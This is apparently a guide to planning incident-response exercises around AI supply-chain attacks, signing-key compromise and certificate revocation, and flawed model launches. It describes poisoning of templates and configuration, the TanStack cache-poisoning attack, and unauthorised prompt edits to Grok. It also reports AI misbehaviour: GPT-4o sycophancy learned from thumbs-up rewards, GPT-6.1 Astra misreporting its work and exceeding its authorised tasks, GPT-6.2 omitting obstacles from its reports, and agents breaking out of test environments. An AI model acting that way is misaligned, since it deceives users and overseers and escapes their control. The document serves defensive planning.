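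In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the code and configuration around fifteen models so that the application added harmless text, such as a banner, to the answers. Signing only the weights, containers or packages did not block the change. They argue from how signatures work that signing the complete bundle would block it, if the software checks the signature when the model runs. They did not measure this, but the argument is sound because an altered file can't match its hash.

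Their percentages are harder to use because the banner appeared somewhat less often with partial signing than with no defence, even though the signature never covered the altered files. They attribute such differences to how each application displayed or filtered its output.

Arif and colleagues also observe that teams often treat templates and configuration as interface code and edit them after signing. A team that changes its template every day must also sign every day, so it will be tempted to leave the template out of the signature. Larkfield's planners can build an inject on this in which the medicines model gives strange answers, but every weight file matches its signature and no key is missing. A team that responds by revoking the signing key has misunderstood the problem.

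### Valid provenance on malicious packages

A release can be malicious even when the signature covers everything and no key has been stolen. On 11 May 2026, for example, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries. The attacker published them within about six minutes, through the project's own release system. One TanStack package gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

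The public registry for JavaScript packages, npm, accepted a TanStack release if it came with a short-lived token from one particular workflow, an automated job attached to the project's code. This system resembled Sigstore's, and the workflow kept no long-lived key that a thief could copy.

Tanner Linsley wrote TanStack's own account of the attack the day it happened, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attacker first proposed a code change from an outside user account. An automated TanStack job ran the code in each proposal to measure how it would affect the size of the software. When the job ran the attacker's code, that code left altered files in a cache of components that different jobs share to save time. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it would have seen no changes.

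Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted a legitimate, unrelated change. The release workflow started, loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them. The files took the publishing token from the machine's memory and sent the malicious packages straight to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. Linsley considers the test failure lucky because an attacker who hadn't broken the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

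This was a signing-key compromise because an outsider gained use of the identity that npm trusted, even though nobody stole a key in the ordinary sense.

Neither Linsley's account nor TanStack's security advisory (OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx*, 2026) states whether the packages carried provenance attestations. CybelAngel reports that they carried valid ones in the format of SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, and calls this the first documented case on npm. Strobes, another security company, explains that npm bases its provenance on the same workflow identity that the attacker had taken over, so no checker could tell these packages from real releases. Both companies have a commercial interest in making attacks sound remarkable, but the claim fits what Linsley describes.

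The attestations were probably accurate in what they stated, since the packages did come from TanStack's release workflow. But valid provenance could not establish whether a stranger's files were running inside that workflow, or whether anybody at TanStack had decided to publish those packages.

CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the systems that build an artifact and sign claims about it. At TanStack, compromising one machine was enough, because the workflow that built the packages could also request the publishing token. Linsley complains that once a project has set up this kind of publishing, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a token, and nobody reviews individual releases. He proposes either manual review or a check that each release came from the expected step. Such a check should have caught the TanStack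 attack, since the expected step never ran.

Linsley also regrets that seven maintainers had publishing rights, which gave thieves seven equally valuable targets. The attacker used none of them, but if each maintainer's credentials had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 30%.

The attack left better evidence than a copied key would have. OSV lists the two workflow runs that published the packages and the minutes in which they did it. But the damage spread beyond TanStack, because the malicious code collected passwords and keys from any computer that installed it, looked up which other packages the victim maintained, and republished those with the same code inside. One project's loss of its signing identity could therefore lead to other developers losing theirs. OpenAI was among the companies exposed.

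An exercise can reuse this attack almost unchanged. The facilitator tells the players that a suspicious release has a valid signature, certificate and provenance, then asks how they would find out whether the company meant to publish it. Larkfield would need a record of approved releases that the release workflow can't write to.

### Taking inventory

None of this reasoning is possible if the players don't know what keys the company has. Larkfield can make an inventory before the exercise or set it as the first task. It has to cover which keys exist, what each one signs, who can use it and what verifies it. Logins and automated jobs that can obtain a signature belong on the list too. Larkfield's might look like this:

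| Key or identity | What it signs | Who or what can use it | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop certificate key, in a file on two build machines | Installers for the assistant | Four engineers, and any program with access to the file | Customers' operating systems |
| Release workflow's Sigstore identity | Manifests for the medicines model | Any code that the workflow runs, including cached files | Larkfield's own servers; nobody is sure about Amazon's |
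| Model key from 2024 | Nothing new | Unknown, since the engineer who made it has left | Scripts at two customers |

A thief could still use the 2024 key, even though Larkfield no longer does, because two customers would accept signatures made with it. The inventory therefore has to include every key that somebody still trusts, and Larkfield may have to ask its customers which keys those are.

The players should also record what each key doesn't sign. For example, if the manifest for the medicines model leaves out the chat template, they should note that, because an intruder could change the model's behaviour by editing the template without using any of the listed keys.

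The easiest question to get wrong is who can use a key. According to the account on traeai, the author of TanStack's size-measuring job had tried to confine outsiders' code to read-only access, but those permissions didn't govern the cache, which the release workflow shared. An inventory based on the permission settings would have missed that outsiders could reach the publishing token. The players should instead start with the release job, list everything it loads and runs, and ask who can change each item.

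The last column is worth testing in practice, because revoking a key has no effect where nobody checks its signatures. Some software only records a warning when a check fails, then loads the model anyway. Larkfield can see how its own servers behave by changing one character in a test copy of the chat template and trying to load the model.

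## Revoking a compromised key without breaking what depends on it

Suppose Larkfield finds malware on one of the two machines that hold its desktop certificate key. Revoking the certificate within the hour, the obvious response, could stop the assistant from opening for every customer, because every genuine copy carries a signature from the same key. The assistant would then be unable to download its own replacement, since it has to open first.

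Before revoking the old certificate, Larkfield therefore decides to treat the key as stolen, stops new signing, lists what the key has signed, gets a new key, re-signs its software and distributes the result. It then revokes the certificate and checks that customers' computers reject it. If somebody is already spreading forgeries, the company has to revoke much earlier and accept the breakage.

### Before revocation

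Copying a key file leaves few traces, so a company that waits for proof of theft may never get it. *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID*, an unofficial guide by Quinn, an Apple support engineer, tells developers to request revocation if they believe their private key is compromised, but not if they have simply lost it. Developer ID certificates are issued by Apple, and developers use them to sign Mac software they distribute outside its App Store.

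Developers can confuse replacing a certificate with revoking it. In *Certificate Revocation Impact*, sjones forescout (2021) wrote that their company had lost its private key and had to revoke the certificate before it could get a new one. Revocation was probably unnecessary, because Apple's *Developer ID certificates* allows up to five application certificates at a time. A company below that limit can create another without revoking the old one and disrupting its customers.

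To stop new signing, Larkfield takes the key off its build machines and disables the accounts that use it. These steps don't stop a thief who already has a copy of the key, and they halt Larkfield's own releases, which is a problem if the next one contains a security fix.

Next, Larkfield lists the version and hash of every file it signed with the key and estimates who still uses each one. The list is likely to omit old installers on resellers' websites and small tools that an engineer once signed for a single customer. Any file missing from the list may stop working when Larkfield revokes the key, and customers will probably be the first to notice.

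Getting a new key can stall because Apple lets only the Account Holder, the person in charge of a company's developer account, create a Developer ID certificate. Quinn notes that this person is often non-technical and may need help. Larkfield also has to store the new key somewhere the intruder can't reach. If it copies the key to the infected build machine, it will have to start again.

In *Signing certificates stolen in data breach*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer explains that a breach at an outside build service exposed two certificates. The developer had been wary of handing keys to the service and had created separate certificates for it. These had not yet signed any software, so revoking them would have broken nothing.

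Before Larkfield re-signs a file, it should compare the file's hash with its record of the original build. Otherwise it may put a new, trusted signature on something the intruder has altered. It also has to check that installed copies of the assistant will accept an update signed with the new certificate. If their updater accepts only the old certificate, Larkfield has to release a version, signed with the old key, that accepts both before customers' computers stop accepting the old signature.

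Distributing the update usually takes the longest. People who use the assistant every day will get the update within days, but those who open it twice a year may wait months.

### Revoking and checking

According to Apple's *Revoking privileges*, developers can't revoke a Developer ID certificate through their own account, so Larkfield has to ask Apple to revoke its Mac certificate. Apple's *Certificates* gives the product security team's email address for these requests. Neither page gives a turnaround time, so Larkfield should ask Apple for one before an incident.

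Finding the right contact can also take a while. The developer with the two exposed certificates asked an Apple engineer for advice and received a link to the official instructions. The developer replied that Apple's other support staff had sent them to the forum. Another participant advised revoking the certificate immediately from the account page, which isn't possible.

The developer also doesn't fully control the revocation date, because Apple reserves the right to revoke certificates at its sole discretion. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* quotes a developer whose certificates Apple evidently revoked while he was asleep. His users then saw a message that his application would damage their computers. It took him almost 24 hours to get his account back.

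Apple's documentation makes it hard to tell how revoking a certificate will affect customers. The *Certificates* page says users will no longer be able to install applications signed with a revoked certificate, which sjones forescout took to mean that installed copies would keep running. But Apple's Developer ID page says installed copies won't launch either, so a planner who reads only the *Certificates* page will badly underestimate the damage.

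Revocation also doesn't reach every computer at once. According to the technology podcast Podfeet (2026), Macs don't check a certificate every time an application opens because people need to open applications offline. Constant checks would also slow launches, flood the certificate authorities with requests, and let the authorities see which applications a person uses. Macs download revocation information in the background, so some accept a revoked certificate for longer than others.

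Larkfield should check the result on several test machines: one with the old version, one with the update, one that has been offline, and one that downloads the assistant from the company's website that morning. A single Mac isn't enough because, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020), several parts of macOS check certificates, and some are stricter than others.

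The medicines model needs a separate check because Apple doesn't verify it. Larkfield has to remove the old public key from each server, then try to load a test model signed with the old private key. If the test model loads, the revocation hasn't worked on that server.

### Timestamps

Revocation breaks genuine software because the verifier can't tell Larkfield's signatures from the thief's. A trusted timestamp can sometimes distinguish them. When Larkfield signs an installer, it also sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together with its own key. The thief doesn't have that key, so he can't backdate a forged signature.

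Suppose Larkfield signed version 4 on 1 February and version 5 on 20 March, and the intruder first gained access to the key on 10 March. Verifiers could accept signatures with a timestamp before 10 March and reject everything else, including signatures with no timestamp. Version 4 would keep working and every forgery would fail. Larkfield would have to re-sign version 5, which is genuine but was signed after 10 March.

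This depends on choosing the right revocation date. If the intruder actually arrived on 10 January, two months of forgeries could pass verification. Larkfield should use the last moment it can show the key was safe, even though an earlier date breaks more genuine software.

Apple makes this kind of distinction for certificates that expire. An application signed while the certificate was valid still runs after the certificate expires. Quinn, in *SDK framework signing certificate expiration*, calls timestamping critical for Developer ID applications and suggests testing it by taking a Mac offline and setting its clock forward. This test doesn't cover revocation. Apple's documentation gives no similar exception for revoked certificates, so revoking one blocks genuine applications signed long before the theft along with the forgeries.

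The App Store works differently because Apple signs the applications there itself. Revoking a developer's certificate prevents new uploads with that certificate but doesn't affect existing applications.

### OpenAI's first incident

OpenAI went through most of this sequence twice in the spring of 2026.

On 31 March, attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, after taking over a lead maintainer's account. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that the library has over 100 million weekly downloads and that the malicious versions were available for only a few hours.

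During those hours, the automated workflow that signed OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran one of them. OpenAI explains in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser, and the application and command-line versions of its coding tool Codex.

OpenAI blamed two settings. The workflow referred to a component by a floating tag, a name that can later point to different code, instead of by the identifier of one exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a rule that blocks packages too new for anyone to have noticed a problem.

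OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April. It had concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate entered the job, but it treated the certificate as compromised anyway. By the time of the disclosure, it had hired an outside forensics firm, obtained a new certificate and published new versions of its Mac applications. It planned to revoke the old certificate on 8 May.

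### Why OpenAI could wait

OpenAI could put off revocation because of notarization, a malware scan that Apple runs on Mac software from outside its App Store. According to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*, the developer submits an application, and Apple issues a ticket if it finds no known malware. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded software, looks for this ticket. The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you still run old App Store apps?* (2026) explains that macOS looks up the ticket using hashes of the application's code, so a thief can't reuse ChatGPT's ticket for other software.

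A convincing forgery therefore needs both a signature, which the thief can make with the stolen key, and a ticket, which only Apple can issue. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new tickets for software signed with the old certificate. Existing copies of ChatGPT already had tickets and kept working, while macOS would block any new forgery by default. Much like a timestamp rule, this separated software from before the block from software after it.

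OpenAI needed Apple's help to block notarization of forgeries signed with its key. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, anyone in the distribution chain can submit software for notarization, not only the developer who signed it. If OpenAI had only changed its own notarization password, someone with a stolen copy of the key could presumably have submitted a forgery from another account.

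There was also a gap between 31 March and the start of the block, whose date OpenAI doesn't give. A forgery submitted during that gap might have received a notarization ticket, since Apple's scan looks for known malware. 9to5Mac has reported on malware that was both signed with a valid Developer ID and notarized. To address this risk, OpenAI reviewed every notarization that involved the old certificate and found no unexpected ones.

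### What happened on users' Macs

OpenAI wrote in one part of its post that revocation would cause macOS to block new downloads and launches of the old versions, and in another that macOS might block new downloads and "first-time launches". The difference could determine whether someone who had installed ChatGPT in January could still open it.

The old copies stopped working even where people had used them for months. heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS displayed a malware warning for the applications and moved them to the Trash, sometimes straight after a restart. heise online's editors saw this happen with Atlas. Current versions ran normally. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Apps auf dem Mac* points out that the warning didn't distinguish actual malware from a revoked signature.

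Users had to guess what had happened. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, one developer suspected a feud between Apple and OpenAI, and Quinn replied with a link to OpenAI's post. In *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, Matiello11 (2026) downloaded Atlas again from OpenAI's website, but macOS deleted the installer with the same warning. The thread doesn't establish why, but OpenAI's website or the user's browser may have supplied an old installer. A fresh download on revocation day would have tested whether the website was the source.

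Podfeet describes a milder case in which a Mac had partly completed its ChatGPT update when it received the revocation. The Mac moved the old copy to the Trash, and the new one opened normally.

AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* reports that OpenAI had displayed notices inside its applications. But anyone who didn't open ChatGPT between 10 April and 8 May couldn't have seen one. Most of the complaints are from people who didn't know about the deadline, so a longer delay might not have helped them much.

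### The second incident

Five days after the first revocation date, OpenAI announced a second. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reported that the attack had affected two employees' devices. The attackers had accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and had taken a limited amount of credential material.

Those repositories contained signing certificates. OpenAI listed keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected, though it didn't say whether the attackers had taken any. It replaced the certificates, again blocked new notarizations and scheduled macOS revocation for 12 June. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates.

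Only Mac users had to act. The App Store rules explain why iPhone users didn't, but OpenAI gave no reason for Windows.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 31 March | 11 May |
| OpenAI's disclosure | 10 April, 10 days later | 13 May, 2 days later |
| Planned macOS revocation | 8 May, 28 days after disclosure | 12 June, 30 days after disclosure |
| Total from attack to revocation | 38 days | 32 days |

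OpenAI called the first period a 30-day window, but it was two days shorter.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began phasing in new controls, including a minimum release age and software that checks the provenance of new packages, but these hadn't yet reached the two employees' devices. OpenAI states that the new configuration would have stopped them from downloading the malicious package. If so, the release-age rule would probably have been what blocked it, since the TanStack packages reportedly carried valid provenance.

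It is normal to introduce controls in phases, and 41 days passed between the two attacks, but devices that can open a repository containing signing keys should be among the first to get the new configuration. It would be even better to keep the keys out of any repository that an employee's laptop can read.

The macOS certificate exposed in May was apparently the replacement for the one exposed in March. In April, OpenAI listed ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 as the first version signed with the new certificate. In May, it listed a later version, 1.2026.118, as the last signed with the certificate it was retiring. A company can replace a compromised key correctly and still have to do it again if it stores the new key carelessly.

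The two lists also show that instructions to users can easily go wrong. The April list gave the earliest versions that would keep working, while the May list, in the same format, gave the last versions that might stop. AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* gives 1.2026.125 as the affected ChatGPT version, not 1.2026.118. People with a version between those two numbers couldn't easily tell whether they needed to update.

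### Was the delay justified?

OpenAI argued for waiting because the block on notarization already stopped most forgeries, while immediate revocation would have disrupted people using genuine software. Waiting let the applications update themselves, so fewer people had to look for a new installer by hand, which is when they are most likely to download a fake one. OpenAI promised to revoke sooner if it found malicious activity.

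The benefit of waiting shrinks over time. Suppose 100,000 people use Larkfield's assistant on a Mac, and each day 10% of those who haven't updated do so. The number left after *t* days is 100,000 × 0.9^*t*:

- after 7 days, about 47,800
- after 14 days, about 22,900
- after 28 days, about 5,200

In this invented example, the first day of waiting to revoke the key saves 10,000 people from a broken application, but the 29th saves only about 520. Real users would probably update less regularly, many in the first week and some never. If the daily risk from a forgery stays the same, another day of waiting eventually isn't worth that risk.

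The main argument against waiting is that users can bypass the block. Volunteers who answered Matiello11 mentioned the "Open Anyway" button in the Mac's settings, though they advised using it only for files from OpenAI's own site. A forger could put the same instruction on a fake download page and wouldn't need to submit the forgery to Apple, so a review of notarizations wouldn't reveal it. OpenAI said it was monitoring for misuse with partners but didn't explain how.

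Slow disclosure makes this worse. For ten days after the Axios attack, OpenAI's users had no specific reason to suspect an installer with a valid OpenAI signature. The company could have warned them about unofficial downloads before finishing the new versions, although an early warning might have alerted the attackers to what they had.

The first delay seems reasonable to me on the published facts, because theft was unlikely and the block was in place. The second is harder to defend. This time attackers had definitely taken some credentials, and The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update after TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports that the group allegedly responsible was already offering to sell source code stolen from Mistral AI, another AI company. Yet OpenAI gave users two more days than before and justified the delay in almost the same words. It may have had reassuring evidence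 that it didn't publish. The deadline had not changed by the evening of 12 June, when *ChatGPT sur Mac* (Onizuka, 2026) reminded French readers to update.

### Decisions for the exercise

An exercise should make the players decide who may revoke a certificate on suspicion alone. The facilitator can report malware on the signing machine, then give the players a forensic opinion that key theft is "unlikely" while the head of security is on a flight. Larkfield could let the on-call engineer treat the key as stolen and ask Apple to block notarizations, since neither step breaks the copies customers already have. Revoking the certificate does break them, so it needs approval from someone more senior, or from a named deputy who can act on weekends.

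The players should also agree what evidence would shorten the delay. OpenAI named only malicious activity as a reason. Larkfield might plan for four weeks if it has no sign of theft, one week if it knows the key file left its network, and the same day if a forgery is in circulation. The facilitator can test the last rule. On day nine, a customer sends in an installer with a valid Larkfield signature, no notarization ticket, and instructions to click "Open Anyway". Its hash matches nothing the company has built. On the figures above, about 38,700 people still have the old version, and the players have to decide whether one forgery is enough reason to revoke the key and break that version for all of them.

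Then the participants need to name the customers who would lose service. Larkfield's list might include a hospital that updates its computers once a quarter, a client whose machines are never online, and people who rarely open the assistant. Any older version the company is keeping for a rollback belongs on the list too. For each group of customers, somebody has to say who will contact them, how, and what they can use in the meantime. Customer support staff should take part, because they will have to explain why macOS is labelling the company's product as malware.

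## How a harmful model gets promoted

Replacing a stolen key would not fix Larkfield's medicines model, because the company tested, approved and signed that model itself. To stop the next harmful model, Larkfield has to work out how it came to release this one. Somebody may have altered the model before approval, or the company may have promoted a different version from the one it approved. The tests may have missed the harm, or someone may have noticed a problem and been overruled. A developer can also make a safe model harmful after approval by changing its instructions or the code around it.

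| What went wrong | Check that should catch it | Question for the players |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tampered with the model before approval | Compare its hashes with those the training job signed | Who could write to the files between training and testing? |
| The developer promoted the wrong version | Compare the live files' hashes with those in the approval record | Exactly which files did the testers use? |
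| The tests missed the harm | Broader tests, then a slow staged rollout | What could this model do badly that nobody has measured? |
| The developer overruled a warning | A written rule on who may overrule it and on what grounds | Who heard the warning, and who decided? |
| Somebody changed the instructions or surrounding code | The same approval as for a new model | What text does the model actually receive? |

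### Altered files and wrong versions

If an employee edited the medicines model's weights between training and approval, the early signature that CoSAI recommends would expose the change, provided somebody compared the hashes.

The comparison wouldn't help if the employee had put false doses for one drug into the training data, because the training job would sign exactly the model it had trained. To investigate, Larkfield would need a record of the data used and of who could edit it. It would also need a test question about that drug to catch the problem before launch.

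A team can promote the wrong version by accident. For example, Larkfield tests version 41, but an engineer points the live alias at version 14. A retraining job could also overwrite the version 41 files the night before launch, while the registry still shows the "approved" label that someone gave the original files.

Early signing doesn't prevent this mistake. If Larkfield signs every candidate at the end of training, its rejected models also carry valid signatures, and a server that checks only for Larkfield's signature will load any of them. This is a good reason to add CoSAI's second signature at publication, preferably with a separate key that signs only approved models. The approval record should also contain the hash of the manifest that the testers used, and the deployment software should refuse any model whose manifest doesn't match that hash.

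A facilitator can check whether the players can link test results to the exact model in service by giving them its hash and asking for the results that belong to it. If they return results for "the March version", they have matched only a name, and the files that were tested could differ from the ones in service.

### GPT-4o: the tests and the testers

In April 2025, OpenAI approved a GPT-4o update that it shouldn't have. No one has reported any tampering, and the intended version went live.

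The problem began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model answers prompts and software rates the answers. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely, so the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

For this update, OpenAI combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

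Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main signal can resist ten units of pressure towards flattery, and three changes each add four. Any two add eight, which is harmless, but all three add twelve, which is more than the signal can resist. Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model could find the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

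The A/B tests also looked good, because users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But they were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up rates and had just trained the model on thumbs-up data. A model that has learned to win approval should do well in a test of approval, whether or not it gives good advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A brief A/B test would record that a user liked a flattering answer but miss any harm the answer might do over the next month.

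The expert testers who spent time talking to the model came closest to catching the fault. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI then considered withholding the update based only on the testers' vague complaint, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

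Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He is probably right, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The testers' concern about tone was a feeling, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar concerns about models that turned out fine. If they had them about most updates, the decision to launch is easier to understand.

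### From launch to rollback

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, a day after starting it, and spent the next two days monitoring early usage and user feedback. By then everyone already had the new model, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. A slower rollout would have let the company monitor the same things while most people still had the old model.

By Sunday the company could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

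OpenAI's account distinguishes two failures, and an exercise should too. The company had no test for sycophancy, which it could fix by writing one. It also had no agreed way to weigh a warning it had received from people against favourable numbers. A sycophancy test doesn't fix this second failure, because the next vague warning will be about something else.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised on 2 May 2025 address one of these two failures. The company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better check whether models follow its published behaviour principles. In some cases, it would also let volunteers try a model before launch.

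OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would become grounds for blocking a release, and the company committed to acting on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests looked good. This commitment would have reversed the April decision if applied strictly, but OpenAI didn't explain how strong a signal had to be or who would decide.

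OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it expected users to find it subtle. It promised to announce such changes in future, along with their known limitations, and concluded that no launch is "small". There is some evidence that it now treats minor updates more seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety document for an October 2026 update, with sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users and simulated mental-health conversations. These sections show that OpenAI tests for such problems, but not whether a tester's unease would now stop a launch.

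### Changes that need no new model

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair changed ChatGPT's behaviour for millions of people without modifying the model's weights. A bad system prompt edit can do damage just as quickly, and it will bypass an approval process that covers only new models.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has described two such incidents in its own statements on X. In the first, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, and whoever made this one had got round it. The company promised extra checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication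 of Grok's system prompts.

The facilitator should ask who is technically able to change the prompt at three in the morning, and then have someone check the permissions. Asking whether prompt changes need approval would teach Larkfield little, because its players will say yes, as xAI's staff presumably would have.

The second incident began late on 7 July 2025, when xAI updated code upstream of the version of Grok that answers posts on X. The update reactivated old instructions, some of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. During the 16 hours the update was active, Grok echoed extremist posts and praised Hitler. xAI later said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, so reverting to an earlier model wouldn't have solved the problem.

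A reviewer who looked only at the main prompt file could easily have missed this. The text a model receives may come from several places, including a system prompt, a chat template, stored user preferences and code that adds instructions under certain conditions. Before each change, Larkfield could run a fixed set of test questions through the live application's code, save the complete text that reaches the model, and compare it with the last approved version. Any unexplained new line would hold up the change. Publishing the system prompt also gives outsiders a chance to spot problems, but only if the published text is everything the model receives.

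Requiring a full week of evaluation for every prompt edit would rule out urgent repairs like the one OpenAI made on that Sunday night. Larkfield might let two people approve an emergency edit after a short set of tests, then run the full set the next morning. An exercise can show whether the players would follow this rule or treat every edit as an emergency.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

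On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

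The model had improved in other ways. It was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. For example, training a model to keep going can also make it keep going when it should stop and ask. An approver who looked only at completed tasks might have thought GPT-6.1 Astra was the better model.

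OpenAI stopped this release despite considerable commercial pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the announcement came on the eve of the company's developer conference and on the day its main rival released a new model. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further.

This case was still easier than GPT-4o's because OpenAI had tests for the fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model released on 3 September, already had sections on obeying restrictions and deceiving users, so the approvers had measurements showing that the new model was worse and didn't have to rely on a tester's feeling. OpenAI's agents had also broken out of their test environments that summer, which must have made it harder to dismiss a model exceeding its authority. Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra shows that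 OpenAI will act on bad test results, but not what it would do if the results were good and a tester was uneasy.

The block applied to one model. On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before the stock-market debut of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

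The replacement, GPT-6.2, had a related weakness. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better in this respect, but news accounts of the September decision give no scores, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the fault OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

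A developer should be careful about judging each candidate only against the last release. If Larkfield allows each new model to give up to 10% more wrong answers than the one before, five releases could raise the number by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without breaking the rule. Jain's remark that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that OpenAI has a fixed standard, but OpenAI hasn't said in these accounts what it is.

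Testers may also disagree about how a new model compares with its predecessor. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both findings could be true, since the tests differed. Exercise organisers could give players a similar pair of results and ask which one they would base the launch decision on.

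The players should also have more choices than launching or cancelling. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded in August to concerns about GPT-6 Astra by expanding its safety testing and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released the model the following month. If an exercise offers only yes or no, players may approve a doubtful model because cancelling it seems excessive.

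### Why it is hard to rehearse overruling a warning

Tampering and version mix-ups make good exercises because the players have something to find. An overruled warning is much harder to rehearse. Players expect the model in an exercise to be harmful, so as soon as the facilitator mentions a tester who felt uneasy, they know the tester is right. They block the model and learn nothing about how they would act on a normal workday with a launch planned for that afternoon.

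The numbers show how different an ordinary Thursday is. Suppose 5% of Larkfield's candidates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the sound ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100 candidates:

- 5 are harmful, and testers flag 3 of them
- 95 are sound, and testers flag 19 of them

Only 3 of the 22 warnings (about 14%) concern a harmful model. A manager who overruled every warning would be right 19 times and come to see the testers as overcautious. In an exercise where every model is harmful, every warning is correct, so the players practise trusting warnings under conditions they will never meet at work.

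On the same figures, a short delay seems a sensible response to a vague warning. Delaying each of the 22 launches by two days for a closer look would add 44 days of delay in total, spread over 100 candidates, and give a good chance of catching three harmful models. Cancelling all 22 would discard 19 sound models. An exercise should therefore examine whether the players can turn "it feels off" into something they can test. With GPT-4o, someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and then tried similar ones with the old model.

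### Hiding the answer

One way to restore the uncertainty is to give players the records from a real launch without revealing the outcome. They see what the approvers saw, including test results, testers' comments and the planned date, and decide whether to launch.

The file has to be unfamiliar to the players. Anybody who works in AI will recognise GPT-4o from a thumbs-up reward and a remark about tone, even under a false name. Larkfield's own older launches are better material, as long as the people who worked on them don't play. A company without past launches could adapt published safety documents. The one for GPT-6 Astra is long and would need shortening, as its section on severe risks starts on page 71. Developers also write these documents to accompany a release, so a player who recognises the format can guess that the model was released.

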